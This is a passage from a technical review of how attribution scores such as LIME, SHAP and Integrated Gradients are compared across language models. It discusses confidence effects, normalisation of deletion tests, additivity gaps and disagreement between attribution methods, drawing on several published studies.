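| ARC-Easy | 0.142, 0.059 | 0.124, 0.197 | 0.018, 0.020 | 0.464, 0.456 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.161, 0.083 | 0.115, 0.184 | 0.017, 0.019 | 0.449, 0.414 |
| CODAH | 0.137, 0.081 | 0.200, 0.194 | not reported, 0.025 | not reported, 0.449 |

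With LIME, the larger model is more self-consistent by cosine similarity on all four sets of questions, but less self-consistent by rank correlation on three of them. With Integrated Gradients, the smaller model is more self-consistent by cosine similarity and the larger one by rank correlation. These published results show that the choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models.

The larger model's LIME scores might be more consistent for the most important words, which dominate cosine similarity, while the smaller model's scores might be more consistent in how they rank the remaining words. Calling either model more self-consistent without naming the measure would then be misleading.

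Admoni and colleagues say that rank correlations are consistently higher than cosine similarities, and infer that models preserve the order of the input tokens better than the relative sizes of their scores. But in their table, the larger model's cosine similarity with LIME is higher than its rank correlation on both sets of ARC questions. The inference would be doubtful even without these two exceptions, because a cosine similarity of 0.14 and a rank correlation of 0.12 aren't on a common scale.

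They also trained the models to prefer explanations whose attributions ranked the input tokens in an order closer to that of the answer's attributions. On ECQA, using LIME, this raised the average rank correlation of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.182 to 0.206 when the trained model produced both the answers and the explanations. Cosine similarity also rose, from 0.081 to 0.097, although it wasn't the training target, so the improvement doesn't depend on using ranks.

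The improvements mostly did not carry over to other attribution methods. Training with LIME did little for the scores from Integrated Gradients, and vice versa. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different kinds of importance. LIME and Integrated Gradients agree on the best of the five explanations about 0.2 of the time, and their top three overlap by about 0.6. Two random rankings would average the same, so by these two figures the methods agree no better than chance, although Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate. A claim that one explanation is more self-consistent than another therefore holds only for the method that produced the scores.

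### False positives in news-bias detection

Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, compared two classifiers that label sentences from news articles as biased or unbiased. The accuracy, precision and recall that Ghosh reports imply that bias-detector wrongly labelled about 8% of the unbiased sentences as biased, while DA-RoBERTa wrongly labelled about 3%. To find out why, Ghosh used SHAP to attribute the probability of the "biased" label to the words of each sentence, then compared the average absolute score per word without rescaling.

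False positives had larger scores than correctly detected biased sentences in bias-detector, but smaller scores in DA-RoBERTa. Ghosh concludes that bias-detector's attributions show stronger evidence for its mistakes than for its correct detections, and that DA-RoBERTa's attributions match its performance better.

For the false positives alone, the figures were:

| Classifier | False positives examined | Average absolute score | Average probability of "biased" |
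|---|---|---|---|
| bias-detector | 37 | 0.0354 | 0.796 |
| DA-RoBERTa | 12 | 0.0215 | 0.673 |

Confidence could explain the difference between the two classifiers. If both had a base value of 0.48, the words would raise the probability by 0.316 in bias-detector and by 0.193 in DA-RoBERTa. The ratio of these increases is 1.64, almost the same as the ratio of the average scores, 1.65. A base value near 0.5 is plausible for a classifier with two labels, but Ghosh doesn't report the base values. This explanation also assumes sentences of similar length and similar amounts of cancellation.

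Confidence is a less likely explanation for the reversal within bias-detector, since a classifier is usually at least as confident about its correct detections as about its mistakes. Cancellation between positive and negative scores could explain it instead. Among the words with the largest average scores in the false positives, "said", "tuesday" and "could" all had negative scores, which means they lowered the probability of "biased". The average absolute score counts these words as strongly as words that raised the probability, so a large average may reflect evidence against the label as well as for it. Comparing only the positive scores would test Ghosh's conclusion more directly. Sentence length also matters, because the same total gives a higher average when it is spread over fewer words.

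Even the signs of these words' scores could depend on the output scale. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds that a feature's score can be positive for probability and negative for log-odds, or the reverse, and that the most important feature can also change. Suppose a word lowers the probability of "biased" from 0.50 to 0.40 when a second word is absent, but raises it from 0.95 to 0.99 when the second word is present. The first word's Shapley value is −0.03 for probability and +0.62 for log-odds. In the 2021 study, these disagreements disappear when the overall variance is low.

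The samples of false positives are also small. Ghosh's significance test shows that the two classifiers make different errors, but it doesn't test the difference in attribution. The finding that DA-RoBERTa makes fewer false positives is well supported because it depends only on the labels. The explanation that bias-detector relies on strong but misleading words is much less certain.

### Studies that repeated their analysis

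Some recent studies tested how their own choices affected their results. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses attribution scores to predict which objects in a picture people look at as they hear a sentence. It uses clamped shares, which predicted gaze better than rescaling methods that kept the negative scores. It reports the results for all the methods, which is good practice. Negative scores may still be meaningful, since a part of the picture that counts against the sentence may not attract people's gaze. Choosing the method that fits best can also make the fit look better than it would on new data.

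*TAME* tests whether its main result is a side effect of token probability. In its Llama model, the highest-scoring 10% of training tokens held about half of the total attribution. Words that set the tone, especially those expressing unwarranted certainty, made up 5.3% of the tokens but held 12.9% of the attribution among the top-scoring ones. However, the scores had a 0.68 correlation with each token's improbability under the original model, so these words could have scored highly just because they were harder to predict.

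To check this, the study sorted the tokens into five groups by how improbable they were and repeated the comparison within each group. Words that set the tone were over-represented in all five, by factors of 1.03 to 2.18 (median 1.86). The result therefore holds in Llama, although the effect almost disappears in the weakest group. Similar grouping would suit prompt attributions, where an analyst could compare output tokens with similar final probabilities and base values.

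*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) varied both the rescaling and the output. Diffusion language models fill in missing text over a series of steps instead of writing it from left to right. The study used one to fill gaps in 1,000 short stories and correlated the total attribution at each of 32 steps with how many words the result shared with the original text.

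When the study attributed the model's generated text, the correlation was near zero in the early steps and grew later. Leaving out the per-token rescaling preserved this pattern but made the late peak less sharp. Using the original text as a fixed output made a larger difference, with a correlation between 0.19 and 0.24 at every step. Over all steps together, the correlation was 0.197 for the original text and 0.013 for the generated text.

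The conclusion that attribution predicts quality only in the later steps therefore holds when the rescaling changes, but not when the output changes. The higher correlation for the original text may be partly an artifact of the method. If a model assigns a high probability to the original wording, the text it generates is more likely to share words with the original. The input may also have raised the original's probability by more, leaving a larger total to attribute.

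## Tests of whether a comparison is sound

Repeating an analysis with different choices shows whether a finding depends on them, but not whether the attribution scores describe the model correctly. The usual way to test the scores is to remove input tokens in order of score and measure how the output changes.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring tokens first. If the scores are good, the output's probability falls quickly. An insertion test starts with every token removed and restores them in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models' predictions, defines two related measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the highest-scoring tokens, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain. Good scores have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

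Nguyen argues that a test of attribution scores should remove only eligible inputs, hold everything else fixed and measure the same quantity that the scores divide up. For a generated answer, this means measuring that quantity for the original answer after each removal, because a newly generated answer would be a different output.

A deletion test has the same problem as the scores, because a confident model's probability has further to fall. Suppose two classifiers choose between two labels, and the same three words supply two thirds of the rise in probability in both (the figures are invented):

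| Words present | Confident model | Unsure model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| All except the three | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Only the three | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Although the words play the same part in both models, the confident model's explanation looks better than the unsure model's on comprehensiveness (0.30 versus 0.10) and worse on sufficiency (0.15 versus 0.05, where lower is better).

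In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models and measured how well LIME and SHAP explained the smaller models. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency often got worse, sometimes while accuracy stayed the same. Both measures are raw differences in the model's confidence, and the match between confidence and accuracy often got worse too. A loss of confidence alone could therefore lower comprehensiveness, which counts as worse. It would also lower sufficiency, which counts as an improvement, so a model that did worse on both measures would be better evidence that the explanations had deteriorated.

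### Rescaling between the endpoints

One correction is to divide by the room available. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses a normalised sufficiency to make comparisons across models and tasks fairer. If the full text gives the highest probability, its formula simplifies to

$$\frac{p(\text{kept tokens}) - p(\text{empty input})}{p(\text{full input}) - p(\text{empty input})}$$

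This is the fraction of the total change that the kept tokens produce by themselves. It is 0.67 for both classifiers in the example.

*Tracing the Evidence* rescales the whole deletion curve in the same way. It divides the input tokens into up to 20 groups, from highest to lowest score, and removes one group at a time. If $f_j$ is the likelihood of the original response after $j$ groups are gone, and $K$ is the number of groups, the rescaled value is

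$$r_k = \min_{j \le k} \frac{f_j - f_K}{f_0 - f_K}$$

The curve starts at 1 and ends at 0 for every model, and a smaller area under it is better. The running minimum hides any case where removing a group made the response more likely.

The study used these areas to compare attribution methods on the same model and the same fixed responses. On Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images and text, the study's own method reduced the deletion area by an average of 18% and increased the insertion area by 7% relative to earlier methods when both kinds of input were ranked together. On one benchmark, the method's deletion area was 0.180 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.103 for InternVL3.5-8B. InternVL may depend on fewer tokens, so the lower area doesn't show that the method explains it better.

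Rescaling between the endpoints doesn't fully remove the effect of confidence either. In the earlier example of two words that add 5 and 2 to the logit of "Yes" relative to "No", removing the stronger word leaves 12% of the rise in probability at a temperature of 2, but only 2% at a temperature of 1. The scores look more accurate at the lower temperature, although only the model's confidence has changed. On the log-odds scale, 29% of the rise remains at both temperatures.

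These curves also depend only on the order of the tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* therefore reports a second measure, which penalises scores whose shares of the absolute total don't match the changes in the response. The two measures can disagree. When only image tokens were removed or restored on one benchmark, the AttnLRP method scored better than FlashTrace on order alone in both deletion and insertion, but FlashTrace scored better in both on the second measure. Even the second measure uses shares, so it can't test whether a score of 0.30 means the same in two models.

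### Rescaling by the best and worst orders

Two models can have the same endpoints and still get different results from perfect attribution scores. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models of four inputs. Both models output 1 with every input present and 0 with none, but the inputs contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other.

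They measure comprehensiveness by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop from the full output over all the removal steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x) - f(x \text{ without the first } i \text{ inputs})\bigr)$$

Removing the inputs in the correct order lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. The second model's output drops by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. The second result is better only because that model relies mostly on one input.

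*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) normalises by the endpoints and then divides by the result for random scores. That wouldn't solve the problem here. A random order gives an average of 0.625 in both linear models, so the ratios would still differ (1.20 and 1.44).

Edin and colleagues instead find the highest and lowest AOPC that any removal order can produce for the same model and input:

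$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

The limits are 0.50 and 0.75 for the first linear model and 0.35 and 0.90 for the second, so the correct order scores 1 in both. (If all four inputs contributed equally, every order would give 0.625 and the formula would divide by zero. No order would be better than another.)

Interactions between inputs also change the limits on AOPC. Removing one input of a pair has no effect if either input is enough, and the full effect if both are required. With two such pairs, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the best possible AOPC is 0.60 when either input is enough and 0.925 when both are required.

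Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve small text classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest possible AOPC was typically about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings before and after normalisation on longer texts.

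| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Ranking of attribution methods: comprehensiveness, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87, 0.47 | 0.97, 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89, 0.43 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93, 0.72 | 0.99, 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25, 0.67 | 0.90, 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.25 means that about three in eight pairs of models changed order. Raw AOPC can therefore misorder models, although how much it does so varies widely between datasets. The ranking of attribution methods changed less. For a single model and input, normalisation can't reorder the methods, because it applies the same subtraction and division to every method's score. Their order can change only when scores are averaged over inputs with different limits.

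Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compare raw AOPC between models, and say the studies' conclusions may need re-evaluation. They didn't repeat the studies, so they haven't shown any particular conclusion is wrong.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, which is feasible only for texts of about a dozen words. For longer texts, a beam search reduces the computation by extending only the most promising orders at each step. Keeping five orders was enough for four of the datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000. A search that is too narrow sets the upper limit too low, which makes the scores look better than they are. If one model needs a wider search than another, using the same width for both could bias the comparison.

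With a width of five, a 100-token text took about a minute for BERT, which has 110 million parameters. Edin and colleagues say the time grows in proportion to model size, so an 8-billion-parameter model would take over an hour per text. Nobody appears to have used this normalisation to compare large generative models.

### Checking the sum

Another test is whether the scores sum to the total change, a property called additivity. Shapley estimates always pass if they average over complete random orders, even when they are noisy. For Integrated Gradients, the test can reveal a real error. In the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, the sum of the scores still differed from the total change by 47% of that change after 200 integration steps.

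Holding the router's choices fixed made the gap smaller for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200 steps. The median fell smoothly from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. The same code reproduced a linear model's exact scores to within one part in 100,000, so a programming error is an unlikely cause.

The gap behaved differently in Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that fixes the order in which it fills in the text before the attribution begins. It fell from 26% at 128 steps to 18% at 256. Nguyen doesn't compare its size with OLMoE's because the calculation hadn't converged. Such gaps limit any comparison of score sizes. If the total change is 0.40 in each of two models, the scores sum to 0.21 or 0.59 in the one with a 47% gap, and to 0.33 or 0.47 in the one with an 18% gap.

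The OLMoE rankings usually beat random ones in the deletion test despite the gap, and they beat random ones for 78% of output tokens in the insertion test. The size of the gap was a poor guide to whether a ranking was useful, since its correlation with the advantage over random was only −0.26 in deletion and −0.22 in insertion. Beating a random order is a low standard, though, because one important token near the top may be enough to do it.

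A correct sum doesn't show that the individual scores are correct, because swapping the scores of two tokens leaves the sum unchanged. Nguyen also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that methods whose scores have the correct sum, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing on some tasks, such as detecting that a model relies on a spurious feature. Comparing rankings requires only that the scores be in the correct order, but comparing sizes also requires a correct sum.

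### When two attribution methods agree

Researchers sometimes treat a ranking of models as reliable because two attribution methods produce it. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) compared three hate-speech classifiers by how highly their attributions ranked the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. BERT, RoBERTa and a version of RoBERTa trained partly on the annotators' marks scored 0.52, 0.56 and 0.59 respectively with Integrated Gradients, and 0.43, 0.48 and 0.52 with SHAP.

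The argument for trusting this order assumes that each token $i$ has a true importance $u_i$, and that both methods report it on different scales:

$$s_i^{\mathrm{IG}} = f(u_i), \qquad s_i^{\mathrm{SHAP}} = g(u_i)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are strictly increasing. Talukdar and colleagues concede that real methods need not satisfy this, but think the agreement in their results still supports the ranking of models.

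The figures from Talukdar and colleagues suggest that the assumption fails. If it held, Integrated Gradients and SHAP would rank the tokens of every post in the same order. The measure depends only on that order, so each classifier would get the same score from both methods, but the scores differ by 0.07 to 0.09. Talukdar and colleagues scored about 11,000 posts with Integrated Gradients and only 1,000 with SHAP. However, if the 1,000 posts were a random sample, chance would rarely move their average score by more than 0.03.

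SHAP and Integrated Gradients may disagree partly because the study treated evidence against a label differently for each method. It set negative SHAP scores to zero. For Integrated Gradients, it took the length of each token's vector of scores, which is never negative. A word that strongly opposes the label can therefore rank near the top under Integrated Gradients and at the bottom under SHAP.

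Even if the assumption held, it would support only measures based on the order of the scores. Suppose the true importance of three tokens is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in one model and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in another. A method that outputs these values gives spreads of 0.95 and 0.69, so attribution is more spread out in the first model. A method that outputs their squares, rescaled into shares, gives spreads of 0.60 and 0.69, so attribution is more spread out in the second. The two methods rank the tokens within each model identically but lead to opposite conclusions about which model's attribution is more spread out.

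Agreement between two attribution methods is some evidence for a comparison, because a quirk of one method is then less likely to have produced the result. But two random rankings of three models would match one time in six, and two methods can share a mistake if both attribute the output on the same scale or use the same replacement for missing words. Disagreement is more informative, as when LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked two Llama models in opposite orders on cosine similarity.

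### Testing the comparison directly

An analyst can remove much of the effect of confidence by comparing only output tokens with similar final probabilities and base values, much as *TAME* grouped training tokens by improbability. This requires two extra runs per output under each model, one with the full input and one with the base input, but no published comparison of models appears to have used this method.

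Matched outputs have nearly equal total changes. Any difference in the absolute total must come from cancellation or sampling noise, and any difference in the largest share must come from how the models divide the credit. Matching can't show which model the prompt affected more overall, because it makes that effect equal by design. It also discards the outputs on which the models differ most, such as "City" when its base value is 0.02 in one model and 0.30 in the other, so the analyst should report how many outputs remain.

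An analysis can be repeated on a second output scale without running the model again. For Shapley values, the probabilities already measured can be used to compute the log-probability scores. For Integrated Gradients, the gradients on one scale can be converted to those on the other. Combining the output tokens both by the mean of their shares and by summed scores also needs no further runs. Two scales and two ways of combining tokens give four results. If a claim that one model relies more on a word holds in only some of the four, the paper should state which ones.

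Published studies have varied some of these choices separately. Nguyen changed the output scale within one model, and Admoni and colleagues changed the similarity measure when comparing two models. The proposal to compare models under every combination of two scales and two rules follows from their results, but it is not an established practice.

Repeated sampling is a more common test. Tropeano and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds because LIME and SHAP choose their samples at random. More seeds wouldn't reduce the error from their choice of 200 texts per dataset. When comparing two models, using the same random orders for both can cancel part of the sampling error. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.06 instead of 0.14. Matching that with separate orders would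 take five times as many samples.

The most direct test uses a task whose correct attribution is known in advance. Nguyen's linear model and the small models of Edin and colleagues provide such tasks, and Walker and Ewetz planted irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems. To test a comparison of language models, an analyst could put an invented locker code in one sentence of a document, ask both models for the code, and attribute the correct answer to the document's sentences. Neither model can know the code beforehand, so that sentence should receive nearly all the credit in both. A measure that shows a large difference between the models would be responding to something other than the source of the code.

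An even simpler test with a planted answer is to compare a model with a copy of itself at a temperature of 2. A measure meant to compare how models use their input should find no difference between them. Shares of logit-difference scores pass this test, and shares of probability scores generally fail it. The test would miss differences in how two separate models react to missing words, because a model and its copy react the same way.
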